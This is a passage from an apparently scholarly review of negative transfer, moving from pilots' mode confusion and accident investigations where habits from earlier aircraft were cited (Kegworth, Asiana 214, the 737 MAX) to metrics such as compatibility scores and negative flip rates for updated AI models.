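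In one example, pilots practised aborting a take-off within a second of an engine failure, while there was still room to stop. When a tyre burst instead, 90% of pilots also aborted, which was wrong because a burst tyre reduces braking so much that the aircraft cannot stop before the end of the runway. The example fits frequency gambling well, since the pilots chose the response they had practised most. The 90% figure is an expert's recollection, and the researchers did not measure it.

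Pennings and colleagues recruited the experts through their own professional network and asked them for examples of negative transfer. The answers can therefore show which errors experienced instructors worry about, but not how common those errors are.

### From airliners to other systems

Most research on mixed-fleet flying concerns aircraft already judged similar enough to combine. In the United States, for example, the training credit described in the FAA's *AC 120-53B* (2013) is for related aircraft from the same manufacturer. This selection may partly explain why Lyall and Wickens found few errors, and pilots who fly less closely related aircraft could make more errors or different ones.

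Airline pilots are also unusual users. They train for each aircraft and have to keep in practice on it. Under the European rules that Learmount and Phelan described, they needed a minimum amount of experience on one type before they could begin to combine two. Most people who use an AI model do none of this before its developer replaces the model.

Pilots also have documents that list the differences, although keeping these accurate takes work. British Airways once used a single technical manual for its Boeing 757s and 767s, but split it in two when the aircraft had become too different. Lyall and New's method starts from such documented differences. A developer that retrains an AI model can list new features, but often cannot list every kind of question that the model now gets wrong. Users may have to discover these differences through mistakes, so the results for pilots could underestimate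 the problem for AI users.

In another respect, these studies could overestimate negative transfer, because a pilot's second aircraft keeps the old habits in use, as the other machines at the French steelworks did. When an update removes the old version of a system, users can learn new habits from each failure they notice.

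## Observations and surveys of mode confusion on the flight deck

Pilots who change aircraft bring expectations about what the automation will do. As airliners with computerised flight management spread in the 1980s, those expectations had more chances to be wrong, and researchers began asking pilots what surprised them.

Many of the surprises involved modes. An autopilot mode is a setting that determines what the autopilot controls. In vertical speed mode it holds a chosen rate of climb or descent, and in altitude hold it keeps the aircraft level. Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the automation is in one mode while it is in another. Bumping a control by accident can cause it. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) published a captain's account of a DC-9 first officer who wiped the autopilot panel with a wet cloth and accidentally switched the autopilot from altitude hold into a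 climb. The crew noticed only when an alert sounded, 250 feet above their assigned altitude.

The autopilot can also change mode without a command from the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or is about to leave its safe speed range. This can lead to an automation surprise, in which the automation does something its operator did not expect or fails to do something they expected.

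### A climb that did not stop

In a NASA study, 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describes how one crew climbed past their assigned altitude:

1. The aircraft was level at 2,100 feet when the crew received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain entered the new altitude, which armed altitude capture, the function that stops a climb at the chosen height. He also selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute.
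2. Passing 4,000 feet, the captain switched to a mode that holds a set airspeed. Altitude capture was still armed.
3. Three seconds later, the autopilot entered its capture mode, which levels the aircraft off smoothly. This uncommanded change also disarmed the capture function.
4. A tenth of a second after that, the captain adjusted the vertical speed to about 4,000 feet per minute. The autopilot left capture mode for vertical speed mode. Capture was now neither active nor armed, so nothing would stop the climb.
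5. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

The captain's explanation was wrong. Capture had armed, but his own adjustment then cancelled it. The only sign that an adjustment could do this was that a label on the display had gone blank. Earlier in the climb, the same adjustment would only have changed how fast the aircraft reached 5,000 feet.

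### What pilots reported

*The Introduction of New Cockpit Technology* (Curry, 1985) reports a study for NASA of Boeing 767 pilots at three airlines, carried out soon after the aircraft entered service. Curry analysed 102 of the 104 questionnaires he received and watched crews on about 40 ordinary flight segments. Most pilots enjoyed flying the 767 more than older aircraft and chose to use its automation. They were most confused about how the autopilot and the automatic throttle affected each other, why the autopilot sometimes turned the wrong way or missed a course, and how to get the flight management computer to do what they wanted.

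One pilot complained that manual throttles stay where the pilot puts them, but with the automatic throttle they had to keep checking the power. Pilots were also commonly confused by a button for changing altitude, which also reset the target speed to the aircraft's current speed. Most pilots who mentioned it thought the aircraft should keep the speed already shown in the window. Someone who had never flown another airliner might well have expected the same.

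Curry also described trouble in the opposite direction, when first officers on highly automated wide-body aircraft became captains on less automated ones. More of them failed the transition than airlines had expected, but the failure rate fell after pilots began flying more by hand to prepare. This suggests that they were out of practice rather than applying the wide-body's rules to the smaller aircraft.

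Flight Safety Foundation's *Transition to Glass* (1999) reprinted two later surveys of pilots in glass cockpits. Researchers working for NASA followed Continental Airlines pilots who were moving to the Boeing 757, which was the first glass cockpit for most of them. Of 150 volunteers, 99 completed all three rounds of questionnaires, the last more than a year after they began flying the aircraft. The pilots were generally positive about the automation but worried about losing basic flying skills and having too little time to look outside. The other survey, by Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, covered 1,268 airline pilots in the Asia-Pacific region. Such surveys are good at showing what pilots like and worry about, but pilots cannot report gaps in their knowledge that they have not discovered.

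Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline for specific incidents as well as opinions. Of the 887 pilots who received the survey, 135 (15%) replied. About two-thirds of them agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. In an earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft, the corresponding figures were about 55% and 20%. Because so few of the 737 pilots replied, those with a surprise to report may be overrepresented.

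Many incidents involved vertical navigation, a function that calculates a path for the descent and flies it. In 38 reports, pilots described trouble with its logic or calculations, often because they could not picture the path it was following. Another 28 reports concerned uncommanded mode changes. Most often, the autopilot had switched from vertical speed mode to one that protects the airspeed because the aircraft was climbing or descending too steeply to keep a suitable airspeed. The rate of climb or descent could then change dramatically without action by the crew.

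### What pilots got wrong in the simulator

Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots on an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service, and six were finishing their training for it. Few had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but the researchers found many more gaps in the pilots' knowledge when they asked about unusual situations.

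For example, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots. On this aircraft, the automatic throttle keeps pushing the engines towards take-off power until the speed reaches 64 knots, so the pilot must disconnect it first. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step and said they would pull back the throttles, reverse the engines' thrust and brake. Above 64 knots, they would not have needed to disconnect the automatic throttle, because a pilot can override it by hand.

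The pilots had similar trouble when asked how to leave the automatic approach mode, which they might need to do to avoid another aircraft. Only three pilots knew all three ways to leave it, and seven knew none. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

Experienced pilots were less prone to some mistakes. Five of the six new pilots entered a target at least once and then forgot to engage the mode that would use it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the groups differed substantially on only three of the test tasks, so many misunderstandings evidently persisted even after an average of about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits.

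Sarter and Woods's survey and simulator test both concerned the Boeing 737-300. *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (1997) collected reports of automation surprises from pilots of the Airbus A320, whose automation can do more without the pilot's involvement, to see whether a different design caused similar difficulties. Sarter and Woods (2000) followed it with a full-mission simulation study under the same main title. They argued that losing track of modes is not simply a failing of pilots.

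In 1990, an A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore after entering a mode in which the engines go to idle and the aircraft descends to maintain its speed. According to Sarter and Woods, selecting a lower altitude could trigger this mode if the aircraft was already levelling off at its previous target altitude, and the pilot had probably not realised that it was. As in the MD-88 simulator, an ordinary adjustment had a different effect during the few seconds of an altitude capture.

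### How experience simplifies a mental model

Flying the aircraft more can reinforce a rule that is only usually right, even though experience should correct mistaken beliefs. Rushby cites Denis Javaux and Peter Polson's suggestion that people unconsciously simplify their mental models by leaving out parts they rarely use. If a mode works only when two conditions hold, and one of them almost always does, a pilot can predict the mode correctly on nearly every flight by watching only the other condition.

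The approach mode on the 737-300 works only if the pilot has first selected a lower altitude. In the simulator, eight of the 20 pilots, including five who had flown the aircraft in service, engaged the mode without selecting one and were surprised that the aircraft did not descend. A pilot who usually has a lower altitude selected anyway could go a long time without learning that the mode requires it. If an exception comes up on one flight in 200, a pilot has about a 61% chance of making 100 flights without encountering it.

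In *What Pilots Learn About Autoflight While Flying on the Line* (2001), Edwin Hutchins and Barbara Holder followed 15 pilots who were moving to the A320 from the DC-8, Fokker F-100 and Boeing 737. They interviewed the pilots in the first days of training and up to three times over about 18 months of flying, although only seven remained for the last interview. Hutchins and Holder reported that the pilots seemed to rely on a small set of simple models that their training had not taught them.

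Hutchins (2007) found in *Measuring Change in Pilots' Conceptual Understandings of Autoflight* that the pilots in the study first mastered modes in which they set a target directly, such as a heading. They took longer to understand modes in which the computer works out the flight path, and their models of the complex modes were still changing after 18 months. By then, according to UC San Diego's *After 18 months in service*, they knew when to expect the automation to work well or cause problems, but still had no complete model of its behavior.

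The pilots had learned where problems occur but not why. That may be enough as long as the software stays the same. If an update changes where a problem occurs, a pilot who understands its cause may be able to work out the new conditions, but other pilots have to learn them from experience again.

Pilots of the same aircraft may also organise their knowledge differently. UC San Diego's *A Longitudinal Study of Automation Skill Acquisition in the Airbus A320 Aircraft* describes three groups of pilots from a related study of the Boeing 757 and 767. Some pilots classified the vertical modes by how each mode controls the aircraft, and others by the phase of flight in which they use it. An update could therefore mislead some pilots but not others.

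### Finding surprises by computer

Testing pilots in simulators covers only a few of the possible situations. Rushby showed how to search for surprises systematically by describing both the autopilot and the pilot's mental model as state machines, which list the conditions a system can be in and the rules for how each event moves it from one to another.

For the MD-88 example, the autopilot's state consists of its current mode and whether capture is armed. The pilot's model is simpler: once armed, capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot turns it off. The two agree if the pilot expects the aircraft to level off exactly when capture is armed or already under way. A program then tries the possible sequences of events and stops if the two disagree. It found this sequence in 0.24 seconds:

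| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed? | Set to level off? | Pilot expects it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of climb | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears chosen altitude | Capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |

This is essentially what happened to the captain in the simulator. The researchers Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had proposed a repair that would keep capture armed until the aircraft was level at the chosen altitude. When Rushby applied it to his model, the repair removed that surprise, but the program found a new disagreement. If the pilot armed capture and then paused the climb with altitude hold, the repaired autopilot disarmed capture. The pilot would expect it to stay armed, which was correct before the repair.

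Rushby also suggested testing a mental model of one aircraft, such as the A320, against the workings of another, such as the A340, to show what conversion training should cover. The same can be done for an update by putting the old version's logic in place of the pilot's model. Every disagreement is then a situation in which someone who knew the old version perfectly would be wrong about the new one. Applying Rushby's rules to the original and repaired autopilots gives these results:

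| What the pilot does after arming capture | Original version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Levels off | Levels off |
| Selects vertical speed during the capture | Climbs past the altitude | Levels off |
| Does the same, then presses the capture button | Levels off | Climbs past the altitude |
| Pauses with altitude hold, then resumes the climb | Levels off | Climbs past the altitude |

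In the original version, changing the vertical speed at the wrong moment disarms capture, so an experienced pilot might have learned to press the capture button again to rearm it. In the repaired version, capture stays armed after the change, so pressing the button turns it off. A newcomer who never learned this workaround would leave the button alone, and the aircraft would level off. The experienced pilot would do worse than the newcomer because of what they had learned, which is negative transfer.

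Rushby wrote the example's rules to explain the method and did not know whether they matched the real autopilot. A list of disagreements doesn't show how often each situation arises or how many pilots know the old behavior well enough for the change to mislead them. Pilots with simplified mental models may never have noticed the fault that the workaround corrects. The search can be exhaustive only because a few states and rules describe the autopilot's behavior, which is not true of a large AI model.

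### Surprises caused by a change

The comparison also separates surprises caused by a change in the system from those that occur because the pilot had misunderstood the old system too. The change is the cause if the pilot's expectation was right for the old system but is wrong for the new one. Only a surprise of this kind can be negative transfer, and even it may not be, because a pilot who had never used the old system might have made the same mistake.

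Most flight-deck evidence concerns systems that pilots never fully understood. The captain in the MD-88 simulator misunderstood the autopilot he was using, and nobody showed that he had learned his rule on another aircraft. The pilots who forgot to disconnect the automatic throttle may have been following a procedure from an older aircraft, but Sarter and Woods did not test this.

Their survey included one clear case of a changed system. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the flight management software at the time. Pilots made 54 reports of the computer rejecting their entries because of these differences, more than they made about uncommanded mode changes. The most frequent problem was entering a new altitude restriction during an approach, because the required format and procedure depended on the version. Pilots were often short of time, and some of these failed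 entries contributed to altitude violations.

Osgood's theory predicts that this kind of change will cause interference, since the task was the same but required a different response. But the reports do not show how often pilots entered another version's format out of habit and how often they did not know which one to use. A newcomer would also have struggled, because the error message did not explain the correct format. The airline was using all three versions at once, so its pilots could not settle into new habits as they might have after a complete replacement.

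Other survey results suggest that experience with a similar system helps overall. Among pilots who had flown another glass cockpit before the 737-300, 42% said that the automation still surprised them, and 11% said that there were modes or features they did not understand. Among those who had not, the figures were 72% and 54%. Only 19 pilots had the earlier experience, and they were rating their own knowledge. But when Sarter and Woods watched ten crews in training, they also saw more problems among pilots from older cockpits. These comparisons are between pilots with different backgrounds, and neither group was new to flying. The overall benefit could also hide a few harmful habits, as in the experiments with text editors.

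More direct evidence of negative transfer comes from a European project on training for glass cockpits. *ECOTTRIS Final Report* (Roessingh, van Gent and colleagues, 1998) describes interviews with 58 pilots and instructors. Errors due to negative transfer and automation surprises both tended to occur soon after training. Many pilots had stopped flying their old aircraft only days before the course began, and the courses spent very little time on how the two aircraft differed. The timing is consistent with old habits fading, but pilots also know least about a new aircraft at that stage, so some of these errors may have come from inexperience.

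Flight Safety Foundation's *Advanced Cockpit Technology In the Real World* (1991) reached the more reassuring conclusion that problems caused by differences between aircraft "seem to be minimal". It attributed more of the trouble to differences in airlines' training and operating policies. Harry Orlady, the retired airline captain who wrote it, drew on two rounds of interviews with pilots who had filed incident reports, including 92 pilots in the second. About a third of the 92 worked for one airline, so that airline's training may have had a large influence on the results.

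Orlady's findings also show how much a survey's timing can matter. In the first round, soon after the new aircraft entered service, most pilots said keeping up their manual flying skills was more of a problem than on other aircraft. Four years later, four in five said it was not a problem. A single survey, taken after pilots have had time to adapt, could therefore miss errors that were common in the first weeks after a change.

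## Accident investigations that cite habits from an earlier aircraft

After a serious accident, investigators, unlike survey researchers, can check the crew's account against flight data and cockpit voice recordings. Several accidents have become standard examples of pilots applying what they had learned on an earlier aircraft, but the official findings support that explanation much better in some cases than in others.

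### Kegworth: the wrong engine

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing away from London when part of a fan blade broke off in its left engine. The aircraft shuddered and the pilots smelled burning. They throttled back the right engine, which was working normally, and shut it down about two minutes after the blade broke. The left engine lost power on the approach to East Midlands Airport, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died.

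In *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire*, Trimble (1990), who led the investigation for the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, gave the commander's explanation for suspecting the right engine. The commander thought the smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin, and he believed that most of the cabin's air came from that engine. Trimble commented that this reasoning "might have applied fairly well to other aircraft he had flown". On the 737-400, however, the left engine supplies some of the cabin's air and also supplies the flight deck directly, so fumes in the cockpit were, if anything, a reason to suspect the left engine.

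Trimble doubted that the different air conditioning on earlier 737s had much influence on the accident. The commander ordered the throttling back only 19 seconds after the vibration began, and he did not confirm until later that there had been smoke in the cabin. Trimble thought he had more likely accepted the judgement of the first officer, who began to say "left" when asked which engine was at fault, and then said "right". People often explain a hurried decision afterwards with reasons that played little part in it. Popular accounts still present the accident as a clear case of negative transfer, and SHP's *Kegworth air crash, 1989*, an article for safety professionals, gives the air conditioning as the first factor.

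Trimble gave more weight to another old belief, the commander's distrust of engine vibration gauges. The left engine's gauge rose to its maximum within about two seconds and stayed there for about three minutes, but neither pilot noticed. The commander said that he rarely looked at these gauges because he thought them unreliable. Gauges on older jets were unreliable, because they also picked up vibration from other sources, such as uneven runways. They were eventually removed from several aircraft types, including the DC-9, which the commander had flown before moving to the 737 in 1987. The 737-400 had a better system, which filtered out vibration that did not match the speed of the engine's rotating parts. Trimble concluded that the commander's distrust probably came from the DC-9, and that Boeing's training had not drawn his attention to the improvement.

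This is misplaced distrust, and it is the best evidence of an outdated belief at Kegworth. But the first officer, a rough comparison, missed the reading too, and he had no bad experience with the old gauges because he had never flown a jet before the 737. The gauge was also hard to see, because the new display had replaced full-length needles with short pointers made of small lights. In a survey of 120 British pilots who had used the display, 64% preferred the needles. But fewer than 10% reported difficulty converting to the new display, and Trimble warned that pilots tend to prefer what they know.

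A coincidence then persuaded both pilots that they had chosen correctly. Just before throttling back the right engine, they disconnected the automatic throttle, which allowed the left engine to settle. The shuddering stopped just as they acted on the wrong engine. Trimble thought only an exceptional crew would have questioned whether the two events were connected.

The official conclusions list five contributing factors:

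- The combination of symptoms was outside the crew's training and experience.
- They reacted too soon, contrary to their training.
- They did not take in the engine instruments.
- The shuddering stopped when they throttled back the right engine.
- Nobody told them about the flames that cabin crew and passengers had seen on the left.

The list does not include any habit from an earlier aircraft. But Trimble suggested that simulator training might have influenced the crew, because nearly every engine problem in the simulator ended with the pilots shutting down an engine.

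### Asiana 214: an automatic throttle that stopped controlling speed

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was too high on its approach to San Francisco. The pilot flying was an Airbus A320 captain learning to fly the 777, with 33.5 hours on it, according to Flight Safety Foundation. He selected a mode for changing altitude, and the aircraft began to climb towards the altitude the crew had set in case they had to abandon the landing. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. He expected the automatic throttle to keep controlling the speed, but his action had put it into "hold", a mode in which it leaves the throttles where they are. The aircraft slowed, sank and hit a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the official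 US report.

He could have learned this expectation from the A320. If an A320 comes too close to a stall, its engines normally go to full power automatically, even if the pilot has switched off the automatic thrust. The 777 can also add power when its speed falls too low, but not in hold mode.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) did not list the pilot's experience on the A320 as a contributing factor. It cited the complexity of the 777's automation and inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. It also cited the pilot's inadequate training in visual approaches, poor supervision by his instructor, poor communication and fatigue. An investigator told Flight Safety Foundation that the pilot was attempting his first visual approach in a real 777 without electronic guidance to the glidepath, and that he felt stressed about it.

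AIN's *Asiana 214*, a trade-press account of the board's meeting, reported that one Asiana instructor knew of at least three other cases in which the 777's automatic throttle had confused pilots. Other airlines told a board member that pilots did not understand hold mode well. Curry had found similar confusion among pilots of the new Boeing 767 in 1985. Their confusion cannot have come from flying the A320, which did not enter service until 1988.

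The trainee's earlier career also complicates the Airbus explanation. An investigator told the board's meeting that Boeing had used the same throttle logic on all its wide-body aircraft since the 767. The trainee had been a first officer on the Boeing 747, so he may have met that logic before. If he had, correct knowledge from the 747 would have competed with a misleading expectation from the A320. Reason's frequency gambling would favour the A320 expectation, since he had flown that aircraft for the previous six years, but the board's list of factors does not settle the matter.

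### The 737 MAX: pulling back no longer stopped the trim

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents clearly involved a change to the aircraft that had made an old rule false. An electric motor adjusts, or trims, the stabiliser, a horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose up or down. On earlier 737s, if the motor wrongly trimmed the nose down, the pilot could stop it by pulling back on the control column.

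Boeing gave the MAX a new function called MCAS, which automatically trimmed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. A pilot in that situation would often be pulling back already, which would have triggered the old cutout and stopped MCAS just when it was supposed to work. *Connecting dots from command to action* (2019), a post on the specialist blog Satcom Guru, explains that Boeing therefore designed MCAS to override the cutout. The manuals that airlines gave their pilots did not describe MCAS.

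Lion Air flight 610 dived into the sea in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 dived into the ground in March 2019, after faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS. The two accidents killed 346 people.

An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, compared the MAX with its predecessors. Satcom Guru's *Flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019) quotes its finding that on every earlier Boeing, moving the column was enough to stop unwanted trim. When MCAS malfunctioned, the pilot also had to use the electric trim switches on the control wheel within the same three seconds. Not all of the old remedies had changed:

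| Pilot's action against unwanted nose-down trim | Earlier 737 | 737 MAX with MCAS active |
|---|---|---|
| Pull back on the column | Stops the motor | Does not stop the motor |
| Use the trim switches on the control wheel | Normally moves the stabiliser back | Moves the stabiliser back, but MCAS can start again |
| Turn off both cutout switches | Stops the motor | Stops the motor |

Boeing had also changed the cutout switches. On the previous model, a pilot could turn off the automatic trim and still use the electric trim switches on the wheel, but on the MAX either cutout switch disabled both. HeraldNet's *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit* reported that the official list of differences between the models mentioned only the switches' new labels. The change could have misled a pilot who knew the switches' earlier, separate functions, but the standard checklist called for turning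 off both switches, and that still worked.

Both crews may have lost time at first by relying on the column to stop the trim, but their later actions show that they were not depending on it alone. The Lion Air captain repeatedly used the electric trim to bring the nose back up. He then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed less, and the aircraft dived. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches to cut power to the electric trim, but could not move the stabiliser enough by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS activated again.

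The old rules may have misled the Lion Air crew in another way. Indonesian investigators observed that the MCAS failure did not look like a typical runaway, in which the stabiliser moves continuously. MCAS moved the stabiliser, stopped, and started again after the pilot had corrected it. The FAA's review of the aircraft listed these repeated commands as a safety issue. A pilot who had learned to look for continuous movement might not have thought of the runaway checklist. But a pilot trained only on the MAX would have learned the same checklist and would not have known about MCAS either. The Indonesian investigators accordingly listed the lack of guidance on MCAS as a contributing factor.

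The day before the Lion Air accident, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, turned off the cutout switches and completed the flight. Their knowledge of earlier 737s may have helped, because the switches still stopped the motor. The two flights allow a better comparison than most accidents do, but the earlier crew had a third pilot in the cockpit to help, and the crews differed in other ways.

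Disclosure alone did not prevent the second 737 MAX crash. *NTSB issues critique of Ethiopia's final report of Boeing 737 MAX* (Hamilton, 2022) reports that after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a notice describing what pilots should do if MCAS activated by mistake. The function was no longer secret, but a notice gives pilots no practice in using the information.

Some of the outdated expectations were Boeing's. Satcom Guru argues that the company's safety analysis assumed a pilot could limit how far the stabiliser moved by pulling on the column, as had been the case since the 707. This was no longer true once MCAS could override the column. The evidence for this error is stronger than the evidence about what the pilots expected, because the analysis can be compared directly with the design.

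### When the press found a habit and investigators did not

In November 2004, a Gulfstream III business jet crashed on its approach to Houston in fog, killing its crew of three. The pilots had not activated the radio frequency that provides guidance down to the runway, so the indicator that shows whether the aircraft is above or below the correct path did not appear on their screens. Another indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is flying too fast or too slowly, was always visible and was the same colour and about the same size. The NTSB's *Crash During Approach to Landing* (2006) concluded that the pilots most likely mistook it for the missing one.

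According to a footnote in the NTSB's report, the accident aircraft had its glidepath indicator on the left, like five other company aircraft. Three others had it on the right. AIN's *Pilots Faulted in Houston Gulfstream Crash* (2006) reported that the accident aircraft's two indicators were in the opposite positions from those on the five, which the pilots also flew. With that layout, the pilots might have looked in the usual place and misread the indicator there. The magazine may have relied on the NTSB's diagram, which shows the reverse of the accident aircraft's layout and has a note saying so.

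Habit could still have contributed, because the speed indicator was on the right, where the glidepath indicator would have been on the other three aircraft. The captain had flown the accident aircraft for only about an hour in the previous six months, and the first officer for about 18 hours in eight months. But on most of the aircraft they flew, they would have learned to look left, where the screen was blank. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor and cross-check their instruments, and added that they had selected the frequency late and had not followed company procedures. It did not use the mixed layouts to explain the mistake.

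The press also suggested negative transfer after Colgan Air flight 3407, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop, crashed near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, killing 50 people. When a warning signaled that the aircraft was close to a stall, the captain pulled back on the control column, although the correct response was to lower the nose. Press accounts said that pilots may need to pull back if ice makes the tail stall instead of the wings, and that the captain might have applied this lesson from training for the Saab 340, which he had flown before. If so, this was the kind of interference that Osgood expected to be worst, in which similar situations require opposite responses.

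The NTSB thought it unlikely that the captain was deliberately trying to recover from a tail stall. It said his actions were inconsistent with his training and consistent with startle and confusion. However, it warned that an icing video in Colgan's training could lead Q400 pilots to think their aircraft was prone to tail stalls.

### A simulator habit and a missing sense of normal

Investigators made a firmer connection between training and the 2001 crash of American Airlines flight 587, whose first officer used excessive rudder in response to another aircraft's wake. In the airline's simulator exercise, a wake unrealistically rolled the aircraft to an extreme angle and the controls had little effect for a time, which could teach pilots to respond too forcefully. On the Airbus A300, the first officer's alternating rudder movements put so much force on the tail fin that it broke off. All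 260 people on board and five people on the ground died.

The NTSB named elements of the training programme as a contributing factor, along with the sensitivity of the A300's rudder controls. It also had evidence from a captain who had flown with the first officer on a Boeing 727 in 1997, before the accident. The captain remembered him using the rudder aggressively in a wake and, when questioned, saying that the training programme had taught him to do so. The captain's account is better evidence of a habit than a resemblance that investigators notice only after an accident. It still does not separate the effect of the exercise from the first officer's own tendency to overreact, particularly since many other pilots took the same course.

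At Melbourne in March 2009, the crew of Emirates flight 407, an Airbus A340-500, entered a take-off weight of 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9. The computer therefore calculated thrust and speeds for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter. The A340 scraped its tail and ran past the end of the runway before climbing away, and it later landed safely.

A pilot who always takes off at similar weights might have noticed that the speeds were too low. This crew also flew the A330 and another version of the A340, and Australian investigators concluded that the wide range of weights and speeds made it harder for the pilots to judge whether a figure was reasonable. Their varied experience seems to have left them without a strong expectation of what the figure should be, which is different from applying one aircraft's rule to another. To establish negative transfer, we would need to know whether pilots who flew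 only the A340-500 caught such mistakes more often. Those pilots might also have accepted 262.9 tonnes, since the aircraft's takeoff weight varies widely with fuel and load.

### What accident reports leave out

Accident investigators examine an old habit only when something has gone wrong. The first officer of flight 587 had used the rudder aggressively on an earlier flight, in 1997, but that aircraft landed safely, so there was no accident to investigate. If an old habit helped pilots in 990 emergencies and caused a crash in ten, investigators would write ten reports, and the habit would look harmful in every one. The reports would not include the 990 successes, so they could not show whether pilots would be safer without the habit.

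Counting accidents is not enough to show whether a recent change of aircraft makes them more likely. If 60% of the pilots in a set of accidents had recently changed aircraft, but such pilots also flew 60% of similar flights, the accident figure would be little evidence of added risk. Researchers would need to know how many flights were made by pilots who had recently changed aircraft and by those who had not, and how difficult those flights were.

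Hindsight is another source of bias, because once investigators know which action was fatal, they can search a pilot's whole career for something that resembles it. Suppose a pilot's earlier aircraft differed from the present one in ten ways, and each difference has a 10% chance of resembling any given error by coincidence. The chance that at least one will match is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Investigators could then find a plausible old habit in most accidents even if old habits never caused any. The Kegworth commander's history contained at least three candidates: his reasoning about air conditioning, his distrust of vibration gauges and his practice at shutting down engines.

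Tracing an error to a habit from an earlier aircraft makes a satisfying story because it explains why a competent person did something that looks absurd. People who retell it may drop the investigators' doubts, as happened with the air conditioning at Kegworth, or even reverse a fact, as happened with the Gulfstream's indicators. A recorder can show that a pilot pulled on the column, but not what the pilot expected to happen. Investigators can ask survivors, but survivors also know the outcome and may not remember what they were thinking. The first officer at Kegworth could not recall what he had seen on the instruments that made him choose the right-hand engine.

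A simulator experiment with a comparison group would be more convincing, provided that the pilots did not know what to expect. Investigators rarely need such strong evidence, because their job is to prevent future accidents, and an easy precaution can be worthwhile even if its connection to the last accident is uncertain. Trimble recommended teaching pilots how useful modern vibration gauges could be. That was sensible advice both for a pilot who had learned to distrust the gauges on a DC-9 and for a first officer who had never used a vibration gauge.

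## Comparisons of old and new AI models on the same tasks and prompts

Researchers can give the old and new versions of an AI model the same tasks, much as Rushby compared two versions of an autopilot, and list the answers that got worse. They can therefore start with the change itself, while accident investigators start with an error and look for an old habit that might explain it.

### Counting lost successes

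Suppose that two versions of a system answer the same 100 questions, with these results:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, but the new version fails 10 tasks that the old version got right. These negative flips make up two-thirds of the new version's 15 errors.

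The first row of the table gives the compatibility score:

compatibility score = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version gets right) = 70 ÷ 80 = 0.875

The negative flip rate counts the losses instead, but researchers divide them by different totals. Some use all cases:

negative flip rate = (negative flips) ÷ (all cases) = 10 ÷ 100 = 10%

Others use only the cases that the old version got right:

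negative flip rate = (negative flips) ÷ (cases the old version gets right) = 10 ÷ 80 = 12.5%

This second rate equals one minus the compatibility score. Multiplying it by the old version's accuracy gives the first rate (12.5% × 0.8 = 10%). The second rate is more useful for studying negative transfer because it gives the chance that the system will now fail on a case where users could rely on it before.

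In this example, knowing where the old version succeeded still helps a user predict where the new one will. The new version is right on 87.5% of the questions the old one got right, but on only 75% (15 of 20) of those the old one got wrong. If the two percentages were equal, the old knowledge would not help the user predict the new version's successes. If the first were lower than the second, the old knowledge would mislead the user.

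### From small classifiers to language models

In 2019, Bansal and colleagues tested whether ordinary retraining preserves a classifier's correct predictions. They trained pairs of small classifiers, the old one on 200 examples and the new one on 5,000, for three tasks: predicting whether a convict would reoffend, whether a borrower would default, and whether a patient would die in hospital. The new classifiers performed better on every task, but they also made errors on cases the old ones had gotten right. The compatibility score, which is the share of the old classifier's correct predictions that the new one also got right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest and highest scores both came from predicting hospital deaths, with two different kinds of classifier, so the task alone did not determine the score.

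Bansal and colleagues counted a classifier as "better" if it more often gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who had the outcome than to one who did not. A classifier can improve on this measure while making fewer correct decisions. If an old classifier is right more than 62.5% of the time, a new one that is right on only 40% of the cases the old one got right must be less accurate, even if it corrects every old error. The lowest score may therefore reflect a fall in accuracy as well as a change in which cases the classifier got right. Developers also rarely replace a system with one trained on 25 times as much data, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

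Language models also show negative flips, where a new version fails on a question the old one answered correctly. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned successive versions of small models for the same tasks and compared their answers. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, Llama 1 scored 72.7% and Llama 2 scored 72.9%. Yet 10.3% of all the questions were negative flips, or 14% of those Llama 1 had answered correctly.

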